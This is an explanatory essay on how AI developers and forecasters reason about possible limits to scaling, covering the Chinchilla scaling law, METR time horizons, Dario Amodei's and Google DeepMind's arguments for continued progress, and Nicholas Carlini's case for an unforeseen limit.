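# How AI developers and forecasters reason about unknown limits to scaling

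## What is being scaled, and what would count as a limit?

In artificial intelligence, scaling means using more computing power, more data or a larger model to make a system more capable. Much of the progress in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has come from scaling. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI increased the computing power used in the main stage of training by a factor of about 1,000,000 between GPT-1 in 2018 and GPT-4 in 2023, and changed comparatively little else.

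Nobody knows whether scaling can continue. Some input may run short, or the method may lack something that no increase in size can supply. AI developers and forecasters have to form a view anyway, because investment and regulation depend on how capable AI systems will be over the next several years. People in the field call computing power "compute" and measure training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication.

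### Where the compute goes

A language model is a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, developers feed it text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Until about 2023, most training compute went into pre-training.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts problems, in mathematics or programming for instance, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Early on, this stage used little compute compared with pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model that learned to reason this way, used 100,000 hours of AI chip time for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute.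 The paper puts the growth in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3 at more than tenfold. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Google DeepMind, observes that over the last year the stages after pre-training have started to match and overtake it in compute use.

Running a model also takes compute. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and writing more steps often improves the answer, but the developer pays for that compute again with every question. Longer reasoning can partly replace training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, thinks that if a model can already solve a task by reasoning long enough, more reasoning is often cheaper than more training. But training with reinforcement learning can enable a model to do tasks that it could not do before with any amount of reasoning.

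Pre-training is therefore no longer what developers scale fastest in late 2026. OpenAI scaled it by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, then quietly retired the model. Kourabi and Patel (2026) describe the leading companies as still refining pre-training while concentrating on compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page for November 2026 reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, is growing 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw capacity of the chips is growing 2.6-fold. Experiments also take a large part of the compute budget, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. A claim that scaling has hit a wall can apply to one of these uses of compute but not the others.

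### The form of a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or compute. Researchers obtain one by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. The classic examples belong to the history of pre-training. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that error falls along smooth curves as parameters, data and compute grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and concluded that developers should enlarge model and data at equal rates. They built a model called Chinchilla to that recipe, and their formula carries its name:

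L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. It is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that really came next.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the irreducible error, which would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. Text is never wholly predictable.
- A and B set the size of the error that comes from having a finite model and finite data.
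- α and β set how fast those two errors shrink as N and D grow.

Hoffmann's team published constants for this formula that fit their own data poorly. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and repeated the fit. They found that the original optimisation had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The formula's general form has proved more reliable than the original constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tried three ways of counting N and found no meaningful change in the fit.

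The table applies the corrected formula at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute grows roughly with N times D, so the compute in each row is about 100 times that in the row above.

| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss (L) | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 | |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 | 0.399 |
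| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 | 0.176 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 0.032 | 0.028 | 1.878 | 0.077 |

Each hundredfold increase reduces the loss by less than half as much as the one before. Scaling infinitely beyond the last row could reduce it by only another 0.061, because the loss cannot fall below E. The smallest model gives the true next token a probability of about 8% (as a geometric average), the largest gives it about 15%, and a model with loss E would give it about 16%.

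The lower two rows extrapolate well beyond the models in the experiment, and the floor itself is an estimate. Hoffmann's original constants put the floor, E, at 1.6934 and predict a loss of about 1.795 for the largest model in the table. That loss is below the corrected floor, so under the corrected fit, which uses largely the same training runs, no model could reach it.

A lower limit on the loss also doesn't imply an upper limit on what a model can do. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of them routine, but whether a proof works may depend on only a handful of tokens in a long text. A tiny fall in the loss can therefore accompany a large change in ability, or no change that matters. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether steady exponential growth in compute will make capabilities grow linearly, exponentially or at some rate in between. They also note that some apparently sudden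 jumps in ability may come from the way researchers score the tests.

### Effective compute and time horizon

Forecasters need a measure of input that counts better methods as well as more chips. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. For example, a developer with twice the compute and a training method that needs a third as much compute for the same result has six times the effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. Multiplying these gives annual growth in effective compute of 11.25 times, which they round down to 10.

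There is evidence that algorithmic progress depends on growth in physical compute, although the multiplication treats the two as separate sources of growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the move from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer that language models use today, and Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size against data. Both changes bring larger gains at larger scale. If that is typical, a halt in the growth of physical compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and in the extreme case that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models, capabilities would eventually stagnate. The same paper also gives a reason to doubt that outcome. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because compute was growing, and under a lasting shortage they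 might find methods that make better use of small training runs.

On the output side, the most widely quoted measure is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it at METR, a research group in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR times skilled professionals on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model can work alone, and models typically finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. The 50% is an average across tasks, so a model may reliably solve some tasks near its horizon and reliably fail others. METR's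 *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that horizons have grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons have doubled about every 196 days over the whole record, and about every 131 days for models since 2023.

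The measure is less reliable for the most capable models. The interval around that 12-hour figure runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, and METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Choices in the analysis also affect the longest horizons more. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and those of earlier models fell by less. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, judged that capabilities were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. If measured horizons stopped rising, the cause could as easily be a shortage of hard tasks as a limit in the models.

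Time horizons are also shorter on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore somewhere near two hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI does in practice, and that the gap is widening at 80% success. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. Still, OpenAI's two figures were 23% and 13% in March, so agents were improving quickly on messy tasks too.

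### Four kinds of limit

Developers can run out of an input to scaling. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust high-quality human text later this decade. If nothing replaced that text and D stayed at 20 trillion tokens, the data term in the Chinchilla formula would stay at 0.028, and the loss would stay above about 1.846 however large the model became. Electricity, chips and bandwidth between chips can also run short. Developers can often work around a shortage, for example by having models generate training data or learn in simulations, so a limit on one input need not limit progress.

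Returns can shrink even while every input remains available. In the table above, each enlargement still helps, but it helps less and costs a hundred times more. Returns to research can shrink too. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining the historical improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. How much this matters depends on the value of the remaining gains. A small fall in loss may be worth a great deal if it brings an ability that customers will pay for.

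A different possibility is that the current paradigm cannot produce certain abilities at any scale. Researchers use "current paradigm" to mean, roughly, large neural networks that developers pre-train on broad data, then train by reinforcement learning, and allow to reason at length in use. One such ability may be forming new concepts from raw data, since today's models learn mainly from concepts that people have already put into words. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), also from Google DeepMind, see no fundamental obstacle that would limit AI to human level under the current paradigm, "broadly interpreted". That qualifier matters because Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's methods are not enough even for human-level general intelligence, but count many of the likely remedies, such as learning continually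 after release, as extensions of the paradigm.

Small technical choices can also impose a limit that looks more fundamental than it is. Khatri and colleagues found that as reinforcement learning compute grows, the share of mathematics problems a model solves rises along an S-shaped curve and then levels off. When they raised the numerical precision of one layer, the plateau rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Adding compute alone would not have revealed that the lower plateau was a limit of the training recipe.

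Finally, people can choose to stop scaling. Investors may decide that the next data centre will not pay for itself, or a government may cap the capabilities of AI systems after an accident or a public backlash. Scaling would then end or pause even though chips and data were still available and further scaling still brought gains. Commercial pressure and rivalry between states make such a decision less likely, but it cannot be predicted by extrapolating from past training runs.

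### Slowdown, stop and three separate unknowns

Any of these limits can slow scaling without ending it. Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks but decline to sort them into frictions, which reduce the pace, and true blockers, which would hold progress on a plateau for years. AI chip sales are a recent example of growth that slowed but didn't stop. By Epoch AI's figures, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter surged in 2023 and has since 2024 grown more slowly, by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which still doubles it about every nine months. Forecasters usually worry about a larger slowdown, a stall, in which the rate of AI progress falls far and stays low, whatever the cause.

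The rate depends on the measure, though. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that nobody has a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. Without such a scale, a phrase like "hitting the wall" has no fixed meaning. In the table above, each hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the previous one, but time horizons have doubled every few months. Progress therefore appears to be fading when measured by loss and compounding when measured by time horizons, and both calculations are correct.

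A limit also raises three questions: whether it exists, at what scale it lies, and in what year developers would reach it. Evidence about one may be of little help with the others. The Chinchilla formula assumes that loss has a floor, but how quickly loss falls toward it as compute grows is uncertain. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) reports curves that match four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard fit, but differ by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predict for a given loss. How many years that difference represents depends on how fast training compute grows. If it keeps growing fourfold a year, as it has for a decade, a factor of 14 takes about two years and a factor of 146 about three and a half. At twofold growth, they take almost four years and just over seven.

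We can know that a limit exists without knowing when it will be reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and the leading companies' compute has been growing faster than the world total, as Epoch AI points out. No group of companies can use more than 100%, so their compute must eventually grow no faster than the world's supply. If the three started at 25% and their share grew by 60% a year, they would reach 100% in about three years. At 20% a year, they would need between seven and eight. The amount of compute they would then have is also unknown, because it depends on how many chips the world builds in the meantime.

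## Why do some developers expect scaling to continue past limits they cannot see?

Some AI developers accept that scaling must end somewhere but expect it to carry AI past human ability first. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, has estimated how likely this is. Google DeepMind has published its reasons claim by claim, while others have offered only a sentence.

### The Big Blob of Compute

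In 2017 Amodei wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which argued that clever new techniques matter very little. He told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026) that he still holds this view. He recalls listing seven things that do matter: the amount of raw compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of that data, the length of training, an objective that still leaves room for improvement at any scale, normalisation, and conditioning. The last two keep the numbers inside the network stable during training. Suitable objectives include predicting the next token and reaching a goal in reinforcement learning.

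Amodei meant the hypothesis to cover game-playing systems such as DeepMind's AlphaGo as well as language models. He considers it basically the same idea as "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that take advantage of more computation eventually work best.

Amodei's main example is the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text, much of it fan fiction as he remembers, and getting better at such text didn't help much with other tasks. Models began to generalise with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a broad scrape of the web. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as developers train on a wider range of tasks. They started with competition mathematics, moved on to programming, and are now adding many others.

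The hypothesis makes a real prediction, but it is hard to refute. Its defenders can blame almost any failure on a shortage of one of the seven ingredients, as Amodei does with GPT-1's narrow data. Clear evidence against it would be a task on which progress stopped even though developers had supplied all seven, and resumed only after someone had a new idea.

Patel objected that nobody has published a scaling law for reinforcement learning comparable to those for pre-training. Amodei answered that Anthropic sees the same log-linear pattern in reinforcement learning across a wide variety of tasks, with each doubling of training adding about the same number of points. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Khatri and colleagues found S-shaped curves in their reinforcement learning experiments, and the middle of an S is hard to tell from a straight line. A developer on that stretch would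 see steady gains and have little idea where they will level off.

Patel also objected, drawing partly on Sutton, that a person doesn't need billions of dollars' worth of practice environments to learn Excel. If models do, perhaps they lack the core of human learning, and developers are scaling the wrong thing. Amodei agreed that there is a puzzle, since models train on trillions of tokens and no human sees trillions of words, but guessed that it doesn't matter. People inherit a great deal from evolution, whereas a model starts from random numbers, so he places pre-training somewhere between evolution and a human lifetime of learning. He added that a trained model learns quickly from the contents of a long conversation or document. Patel then asked why companies build so many practice environments if that kind of learning is already good enough. Amodei replied that the environments are meant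 to produce general ability, as broad web text did for GPT-2. He may be right, but his argument relies heavily on that one precedent.

### What fills the other 10%

Amodei gives a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He says his confidence was about 50% in 2019, when he first saw language models improve with scale.

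Amodei told Patel that about half of the remaining 10% is for outside shocks, such as turmoil inside several AI companies at once or an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. The other half is for tasks whose results are hard to check, like planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to these tasks, because a program can test whether code runs but cannot reliably judge whether a novel is good. Patel thought this worry suggested that Amodei doubted the models' ability to generalise. Amodei said that skills already carry over from checkable tasks to others, and that in the bad case AI would master everything checkable but only some of the rest.

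Amodei sets none of the 10% aside for a limit that nobody has identified. The first 5% is for outside events that would interrupt scaling, and the second is for a weakness he can already name. His reason for not going much above 90%, that "the world is so unpredictable", could be read broadly enough to include an unknown technical barrier, but the first 5% would then have to cover that barrier along with wars and corporate crises.

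Whether the evidence supports the rise from 50% to 90% depends on how far AI has already come. Suppose there was an even chance in 2019 that a limit lay somewhere between that year's models and the country of geniuses, and that any such limit was equally likely to be anywhere along the way. Getting halfway without meeting it would raise the chance that there is no limit from 50% to 67%. The chance would reach 90% only after AI had covered about 89% of the distance. Amodei does think that AI is nearly there, and he uses "the end of the exponential" to mean the arrival of these systems, not a slowdown. Someone who thinks that AI has come only halfway cannot get to 90% from the same evidence. There is no agreed scale for general capability, so nobody can measure which of them is right.

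Amodei's figure for 2019 is also from memory. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), he discusses the same moment and says that after GPT-2 he and his colleagues were convinced that there was "no limit" and that predicting the next word "just absolutely has to work". The two accounts may refer to different claims, one about language models improving and the other about human-level AI. But it is hard to say how much he has learned since 2019 without a record of the odds he gave at the time.

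### Confidence without odds

Most public statements from developers are less specific than this. In 2026 Amodei told the Financial Times that "There's no end to the rainbow" and that Anthropic saw nothing slowing down, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"*. He gave no date and named no result that would prove him wrong. He was much more modest in 2024, when the investor Nicolai Tangen asked him about scaling timelines and he said "I can't predict it", as quoted in the essay *Two Anthropics*.

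OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the best-known statement of this kind when he posted "There is no wall" on X on 14 November 2024. Hürriyet Daily News' *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?* notes that he did not elaborate. Industry insiders had begun to say that more data and power were no longer improving language models as quickly as before, and the critic Gary Marcus was calling the idea that scaling would turn such models into general intelligence "just a fantasy".

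Whether Altman was right depends on what he meant by a wall. If he meant that larger pre-training runs would keep producing gains as before, OpenAI's retreat from GPT-4.5 is evidence against him. If he meant that AI would keep getting more capable, he was right. METR's time horizons have grown many times over since then, while developers were mainly scaling reinforcement learning and reasoning. Unlike Amodei's 90% forecast, which has a deadline, Altman's post is an open-ended expectation about future progress, with no probability, date or test that could be used to score it.

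### DeepMind's planning assumption

To plan its safety research, Google DeepMind had to decide which kind of AI to prepare for. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote down the assumptions behind the plan. The first is that the current paradigm will remain the dominant way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines the current AI paradigm more broadly than most people would. The definition covers scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into abilities, and finding algorithms that do so more efficiently. In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025), Filan asked Albanie, who worked mostly on this part of the paper, what would fall outside the paradigm. Albanie said that replacing today's transformer networks would not, and that even evolutionary search, which improves systems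 by variation and selection, would probably fit. His examples of a break were software copies of human brains and perhaps hand-built logical systems. Filan pointed out that a looser assumption is easier to believe but justifies less research. The broad definition also makes an unseen limit harder to notice, because the assumption that the paradigm will continue would still hold if transformers stopped improving and another kind of network took over.

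Shah and colleagues consider two objections that would falsify it. Progress within the paradigm may slow to a crawl before AI becomes dangerous, or a new paradigm may replace the current one. They answer the first with three claims and the second with another three:

1. Large increases in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency have driven AI's progress over the long run.
2. These inputs can plausibly keep growing at their historical rates for five years.
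3. That growth will keep producing meaningful gains in capability.
4. The current paradigm has a head start in expertise and capital over any new competitor.
5. While it keeps delivering, researchers and investors have less reason to back alternatives.
6. No mature alternative shows anything close to the same promise.

The first claim has the strongest evidence, and Shah and colleagues call it strongly supported. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. Algorithms also improved. By 2019, developers needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For language models, the compute needed to reach a given performance has halved about every eight months.

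For the second, they rely on Epoch AI's estimates of power, chips, data and processing delays up to 2030. They have no comparable study of future algorithms, and say only that they see no clear evidence that algorithmic progress will slow as long as compute and data keep growing.

An unseen limit would most directly affect the third claim, because plentiful inputs don't help if adding more of them no longer improves capability. Shah and colleagues defend this claim in a single paragraph, arguing that the paradigm has long turned compute and data into capability, so it would be surprising if that stopped, "though such an outcome is certainly possible". They rate the support for the claim as reasonable, with some uncertainty. They are therefore least confident in the part of the argument that extrapolates beyond what anyone has observed.

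They argue only as far as 2030 because they cannot make informed estimates of the inputs beyond then, and because longer plans are of little use in such a fast-moving field. They expect the paradigm to last longer than that. Albanie told Filan that a new plan was highly likely before 2030 and that the current one does not depend on what happens afterwards.

The consequences of being wrong also differ between the two objections. If progress stalls, much of the planned research loses its relevance, but the severe harms it was meant to prevent also become less likely. If a new paradigm takes over, dangerous AI may still arrive, and many of the plans will no longer fit it, so DeepMind would have to rethink its approach from the start. Continued scaling only has to be plausible to justify this kind of planning. Someone using the same argument to decide whether to build a data centre needs much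 stronger evidence, because a stall would be expensive for them.

### How far a track record reaches

Amodei and DeepMind both rely on the fact that progress has continued so far. Amodei writes that AI's abilities have risen smoothly, even though the public decides every few months that AI is hitting a wall or about to be transformed. He concedes that the exponential growth may not continue, but notes that it has lasted a decade.

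Past progress is some evidence that scaling will continue, because each year of it rules out the limits that would have appeared by then. Informed people had also taken those limits seriously. Amodei and Midha recall the conventional wisdom that language models could not reason at all. Then GPT-3 wrote simple Python programs that its developers couldn't find in its training data, although Python made up only between 0.1% and 1% of what they had scraped from the web. This record is a good reason to doubt the next claim that scaling has reached a limit. But it also shows that people, including developers, are bad at locating limits, so there is no particular reason to think that developers would have spotted a real one if it were close.

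Filan suggested quantifying the record with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event that has not happened yet. If the paradigm has gone 12 years without failing, the chance of failure in any one year is roughly one in 12. The full formula gives a 72% chance that it lasts another five years and a 57% chance that it lasts another ten. If we start counting seven years ago instead, the chance of five more years drops to 62%. All of these are well below 90%. But Amodei thinks the country of geniuses may be only a year or two away, and the paradigm has to last only until then. The formula gives an 87% chance that it lasts two more years. His confidence therefore depends more on the goal being near than on scaling continuing for long.

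The rule treats every year alike and uses no information about AI. Other technologies could provide some evidence. DeepMind's paper compares the fourfold annual growth in training compute with the fastest growth in mobile phone adoption (twofold a year, 1980–1987), solar installation (1.5-fold, 2001–2010) and human genome sequencing (3.3-fold, 2008–2015). Shah and colleagues use the comparison to show that the growth in compute is unusual and that its feasibility needs a careful check. The rates for the other three technologies are peaks, so growth slowed afterwards in each case. Those peaks lasted seven to nine years, while training compute had already kept up its pace for 14. This could mean that AI is different or that a slowdown is overdue, but three cases chosen for their speed aren't enough to tell which.

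Selection bias also makes trends look more durable than they generally are, because the trends people ask about are those that have not yet stopped. Lines of research that hit a limit early have no decade-long record to cite.

The record of progress also combines the growth of pre-training, the turn to reinforcement learning and the use of more compute to answer each question. When one source of gains weakened, developers found another. This is good evidence that the field can get around obstacles, and it supports the paradigm in DeepMind's broad sense. It is weaker evidence that any particular method has no limit, and it doesn't guarantee that another method will exist when developers need one.

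### No known law forbids it

Developers also argue that they know of nothing that would stop progress. Shah and colleagues see "no obviously insurmountable barriers" in the near future, and no reason for progress to end at human level. They point to tasks where AI already outperforms people. In 2024 the best chess program had a rating of 3643, against 2882 for Magnus Carlsen at his peak. With that difference, the program would be expected to score 98.8% of the points in a match. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins more accurately than any scientist.

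These cases show that human ability is not a natural stopping point, but they all have a clear measure of success. A chess game has a winner, and researchers can compare a predicted protein with a measured one. Amodei is more confident of progress on checkable tasks like these than on others, and the cases provide little evidence about tasks such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

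The absence of a known barrier is weak evidence that none exists unless someone would probably have found one. An engineer who says that no law forbids a longer bridge can check for problems using a theory of materials. AI developers have only scaling laws, which are curves fitted to data. Khatri and colleagues found that low numerical precision in one layer was limiting a model's results by training with low and with higher precision in that layer. Before such an experiment, developers cannot distinguish an undiscovered limit from the absence of one.

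Amodei does recognise limits where he has a theory to go by. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and he told Patel that this can't go on forever because the world economy is only so large. DeepMind likewise extends its argument only to 2030. Both think scaling has enough room left to reach the systems they have in mind, not that it is endless. To support that view, they need an estimate of how much more scaling those systems require, and the lack of a known barrier does not supply one.

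### Money and talent flow to obstacles

In a 2023 discussion with Midha about what might hold scaling back, Amodei's biggest reason for confidence was that more money was going in. The most expensive models then cost about $100 million each, and he expected models costing $1 billion the following year and several billion, perhaps $10 billion, in 2025. DeepMind makes a similar economic argument, that the reward for automating work is enormous because wages and other pay for work make up over half of the world's economic output.

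Spending more money is a good way to deal with shortages. If chips or electricity run short, prices rise and people have a reason to make more. If a model is weak at programming, its developer can pay for more programming examples. Money is less useful against a limit that nobody has located, because nobody knows what to buy.

Shah and colleagues expect developers' willingness to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to depend largely on whether intermediate models keep improving. If one generation of models disappoints, developers could cut funding for the research that might have found a way around the problem, which could turn a temporary difficulty into a stall.

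Companies have built data centres for the current paradigm, and universities and online courses train people for it. Coursera alone counted 6.8 million enrolments in AI courses in 2023. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind argue from this head start that a rival approach is unlikely to take over soon, though they note that the rising cost of frontier models makes cheaper approaches more attractive. The same concentration would be a drawback if the current paradigm did reach a ceiling, because few people would have a developed alternative.

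### What insiders know, and what they stand to lose

Developers see results long before anyone else does. Amodei bases part of his confidence on how the models planned for the next few months are performing inside Anthropic. His statement that reinforcement learning scales smoothly across many tasks is also based on data that outsiders can't inspect. This early access is a reason to take developers seriously about the near future, but a company that knows how its latest training run went still has no private information about a run a hundred times larger that nobody has attempted.

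Companies also announce their successes and say less about their disappointments. OpenAI, for example, retired GPT-4.5 quietly. An outsider who hears only the announcements will think scaling goes more smoothly than it does.

Developers also have a large financial stake in whether scaling continues. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* noted that the value of such businesses depends on the continued spread of AI, and said it expected Anthropic's value to top $1 trillion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a business plan built on AI that improves AI, and puts the company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. He also quotes a Wall Street Journal figure of around $450 billion for cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. NDTV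 Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company told investors much of its infrastructure cost is fixed while its revenue depends on use, so slower growth than expected could strain its cash and raise the risk of default.

A company with commitments like these has a strong reason to sound confident in public and an equally strong reason to forecast accurately in private, since a mistake could ruin it. Spending is therefore better evidence of what developers believe than interviews are. In February 2026, the month of his interview with Patel, Amodei was spending more cautiously than the largest technology companies. According to Fortune (2026), his reason was that even a slight miscalculation could sink Anthropic. This caution is consistent with his 90% estimate, which covers a whole decade, because a company has to pay for its compute every year and can go bankrupt if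 the progress it expects arrives two years late.

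## Why do others expect a limit that nobody has identified?

Amodei's 90% forecast leaves almost no room for a technical barrier that nobody has thought of. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) still expected one when he wrote *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* in March 2025, a week before starting work at Anthropic. He believed that something fundamental would keep language models from improving exponentially, but had "no earthly idea" what. He admitted that his only evidence was a general argument that people who scale something up by many orders of magnitude usually run into problems they did not foresee.

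Carlini asked for wide margins of error rather than concluding that AI would stall. He would not be surprised if language models did most economically useful mental work better than experts within three to five years, or if after five years they had become cheaper and somewhat better without changing the world very much. He thought something in between was more likely. This forecast rules out very little, and he put no probabilities on the two extremes.

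He did name early signs of each. He would become much more sceptical of rapid growth if nobody showed within a year or two how to train new models on the outputs of current ones. A run of disappointing models like GPT-4.5, with little gain from further training, would point to a plateau. So far, the evidence on both has favoured growth. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on their own outputs at large scale, and models have improved greatly since GPT-4.5. But his five years run until March 2030, so a plateau that began in 2027 would still fit what he wrote.

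### Towers, vacuum tubes and Apollo

Carlini describes someone trying to reach the moon by building taller and taller towers, then switching to a hot-air balloon. The balloon gets much higher, but neither can reach the moon. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, makes a similar comparison in an article by Milmo, *‘We could hit a wall’*. He argues that if human-level AI needs a fundamentally different approach, building more data centres for today's models is like building taller ladders. These analogies illustrate what a limit would be like, but they don't make one more likely. Physics rules out reaching the moon by ladder, but Carlini points out that no comparable law is known for language models.

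His example from computing is more informative. Early computers used vacuum tubes, and for physical reasons nobody could ever have packed a million of them into a square inch. People could name that limit in advance, but it applied only to one component, and computers went on improving after engineers invented the transistor. Compute per dollar has grown for six decades, at a rate Genewein and colleagues estimate as 1.5-fold a year, which multiplies it more than 30 billion times. This history supports Carlini's generalisation if it means that growth will run into trouble, but it is evidence against the stronger reading, that the trouble will end the growth.

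The Apollo programme fits the stronger reading better. NASA received 0.1% of the US federal budget when it was founded in 1958. Its funding grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four. Five years later its share of government spending had halved, and it never recovered. An observer in the mid-1960s could reasonably have predicted a moon base. They could not have foreseen the stall from the record of rockets and landings, because its cause was political and financial.

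Carlini sees a similar reliance on brute force in AI. The most expensive training run of 2019, for GPT-2, cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, and five years later the most expensive cost a thousand times more. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives a reason such growth may be temporary. Before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and vast amounts of text and office work were digital. AI companies could grow quickly by diverting existing resources instead of building from nothing, but some of those resources will eventually run out.

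Unlike Apollo, AI has customers. Timothy B. Lee, in Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025), accepts that technology companies are investing a larger share of the economy than Apollo took in its peak year. He still doubts that the spending is a bubble, because industry leaders such as Mark Zuckerberg and Satya Nadella say they are racing to fill orders they already have. But this demand protects only part of the spending. Milmo reports that Morgan Stanley expects $2.9 trillion of data centre investment by 2028, with only half coming from the cash flow of the largest technology companies. Much of the rest will be borrowed money, which could disappear after one disappointing year. Carlini notes that if funding ran out, we might not find out for a long time whether the models would have reached the capabilities expected of them.

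### Who has to prove what

Carlini first argues that anyone who claims they can build a machine that does everything a person can do, only better, has the burden of showing that it is possible. They can't simply challenge others to prove it impossible, and having cleared several hurdles doesn't show that no higher one lies ahead. But he then suggests that if someone has demonstrated a trend across six orders of magnitude and predicts another three, the doubter may have to explain why it should break.

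Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. A forecast that a model's error will keep falling for three more orders of magnitude of training compute extends a measured curve by half its length. That much growth would take about five years if compute quadrupled each year. A forecast that the result will be human-level AI also needs a link from error to ability, and nobody has a reliable formula for that link. The doubter therefore needs to justify rejecting the first forecast, but a developer who makes the second needs to justify it to the doubter.

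A burden of proof only determines who has to argue next, but investors and regulators have to act before the argument is over, so they need a probability. Laplace's rule of succession, applied to orders of magnitude instead of years, gives a 70% chance that a trend that has held for six orders of magnitude will hold for three more. On that crude estimate, scaling is more likely than not to continue that far, but the 30% chance that it won't is a good reason for doubt, even for someone who can't name an obstacle.

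Carlini advises people who believe in a fundamental limit to write down in advance something specific that language models will never do, and to agree to admit they were wrong if a model does it. He has given up two beliefs about limits himself. Around 2021, he thought it obvious that a model trained to predict the next token would never give coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs, and he was fairly certain that such a model would not form an internal picture of the world.

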